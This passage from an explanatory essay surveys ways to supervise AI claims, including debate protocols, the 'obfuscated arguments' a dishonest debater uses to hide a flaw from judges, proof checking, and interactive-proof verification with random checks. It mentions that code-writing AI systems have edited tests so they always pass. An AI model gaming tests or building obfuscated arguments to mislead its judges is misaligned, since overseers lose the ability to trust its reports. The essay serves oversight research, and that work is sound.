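A supervisor can instead ask about the system's record. A source can support the claim "This system was right about 940 of 1,000 similar proteins." Similarly, no source can report next year's inflation, but one can report how accurate a forecaster has been. The record is useful only if the new case resembles the old ones, which is least certain when the forecast concerns something unprecedented.

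There may be no outcome to check a value judgement against. Sources can establish a drug's price and side effects, but not whether an extra month of life is worth them. A source can also support the claim "Most oncologists recommend this drug", but that is a claim about oncologists and doesn't settle whether the drug is worth taking. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk on questions of value than in mathematics. A procedure could rule on the factual premises of a recommendation and leave the choice to whoever has the authority to make it.

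### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Some claims have plenty of sources, but the procedure still can't settle them because the argument is too long. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. They called these obfuscated arguments.

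Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and cites a test that detects this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge, but in their physics debates they could not find a way to tell such arguments from honest ones.

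The general method is to choose a statement that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat. Each step sounds like something an honest debater would say. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one mistake, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. Attaching a genuine quotation to every step wouldn't help if the mistake is in how one step leads to the next.

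*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until it is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns points by correctly predicting how Bob's estimates contradict one another or the final human judgement. If she has hidden one false statement among ten and doesn't know where it is, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. She can't reliably say where he is wrong, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

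The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by expressing a little doubt about every step. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps to be right, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do.

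If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem, but three of its authors found and corrected the mistake.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but said the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had started with, because it excludes any argument in which small errors can build up. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They don't know how often such evidence exists, or whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell that they were independent. The protocol therefore depends on judging whether evidence is independent, which is also what makes it hard to count sources.

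*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and illustrates it with something close to a dispute over sources. Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a statistical assumption, and everyone has agreed to follow the majority. If the majority does not in fact support it, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts in favour. Bob then has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one of those papers at random, and at least a 94% chance with ten checks. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one mistake could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

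A supported verdict establishes the truth only if each check confirms both that the paper supports the claim and that the paper is correct. A judge who checked only for support would get a reliable count of the papers that support the claim. That count is more useful than a few quotations chosen by advocates, but the claim could still be false, because a whole field can share a mistake.

### Proofs, program runs and experiments

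Some new claims come with evidence that a supervisor can test directly. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time, and many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A judge restricted to earlier publications would have found many papers that relied on the hypothesis and none that refuted it.

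Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether every step of a formally written proof follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. It checks every step no matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive they are, so a mistake can't go unnoticed in a long proof as it can in a long debate. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one, for example that it defines 3-SAT and running time correctly, and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. This takes far less reading than going through the whole proof, and an opponent can point to any definition that looks wrong.

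Running a program can do the same for some claims about software. If an AI system says that a program crashes on a certain input, the supervisor can run it on that input to check. A claim that the program never crashes is much harder to test, because a thousand successful runs leave other inputs untried. The claimant must also have no control over the test. Li, Xun and colleagues point out that AI systems trained to write code have sometimes edited the tests to make them always pass.

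For claims about the physical world, the nearest equivalent is a repeated experiment. If a treatment does nothing, a study using the usual 5% threshold will wrongly find an effect about once in 20 times. Two independent studies will both do so about once in 400. But a second laboratory using the same faulty instrument will repeat the mistake. Some experiments, such as the Swedish mammography trial, would also take years to repeat.

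The procedure described earlier could accept all three kinds of evidence. Neutral software would run the proof checker or the program instead of searching a source for a quotation, or someone other than the claimant would repeat the experiment. The judge would then decide whether the result supports the claim as worded.

### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends this idea to a person who questions an AI system. In an interactive proof, a method from complexity theory, a limited verifier tests a powerful prover with challenges until the chance of being fooled is small. In this paper, the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The AI system's explanations may help the person decide what to examine, but only passed checks count towards acceptance.

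The main example is an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping, then picks one at random and checks it against the records. If at least one of 100 requirements fails, each random pick has at least a 1% chance of finding a failure, whatever the system outputs.

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

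h = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by h. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. If the organiser tolerates a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, the evidence must reach 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that the risk is then at most 5%, even if the system adapts its answers to everything the organiser has asked.

This works well when each check is informative. To check a claimed product of two large matrices (grids of numbers), a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time. With illustrative error rates, five such checks limit false acceptance to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices once by hand leaves a 6.2% risk, because a long calculation has more chances for error.

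The schedule is much less convenient. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, h is 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks for the evidence to reach 20. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks, and would catch most conflicts if the organiser's mistakes were independent. Long reviews also make true claims more likely to be rejected, since one mistaken failure is enough to reject a claim.

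Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people. They ran a looser simulation in which one AI model questioned another, without random checks or an evidence threshold. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones. Of the answers it accepted, 93.5% were correct, compared with 76% of all the initial answers. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Only 15% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 19% of all the initial answers. That drop could be due to chance, but Haiku's acceptance was no reason to trust an answer on this exam.

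The guarantees depend on demanding assumptions. The claim must be definitely true or false and must not change during the review. The values of q and c must hold after any conversation, even one in which the system presents accurate records confusingly. For true claims to pass, the system must also reliably supply the records requested, and the person must have time for enough checks.

Source checks could meet some of these conditions if the claim were about the citations themselves. Suppose a supervisor checks a report's citations at random to rule out that 10% or more of them fail to support their sentences. If the checks are 99% reliable, 29 passes are enough, and a flawless report has at least a 75% chance of passing if the passages are available. If the checks are 90% reliable, the supervisor needs 32 passes, and a flawless report is guaranteed only a 3% chance of passing. Rashkin and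 colleagues' trained annotators matched experts less than 90% of the time. A higher average wouldn't be enough either, because c has to hold for the most confusing passage a system can find.

If the claim is about the world, source checks fail earlier. A false claim that its source does support passes every correct support check, so q and h are both 1, and passes add no evidence, however many there are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that checking a source doesn't show that the source is right.

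A supervisor could get a useful value of q by drawing sources at random from a fixed pool instead of letting the claimant choose them. If at most one in ten reviews in the pool would support any given false claim, q for the first draw is at most 0.1. Someone would first have to establish the one-in-ten figure, perhaps by comparing old reviews with later findings. The second draw would count as much as the first only if a mistake in the first review didn't make the same mistake more likely in the second.
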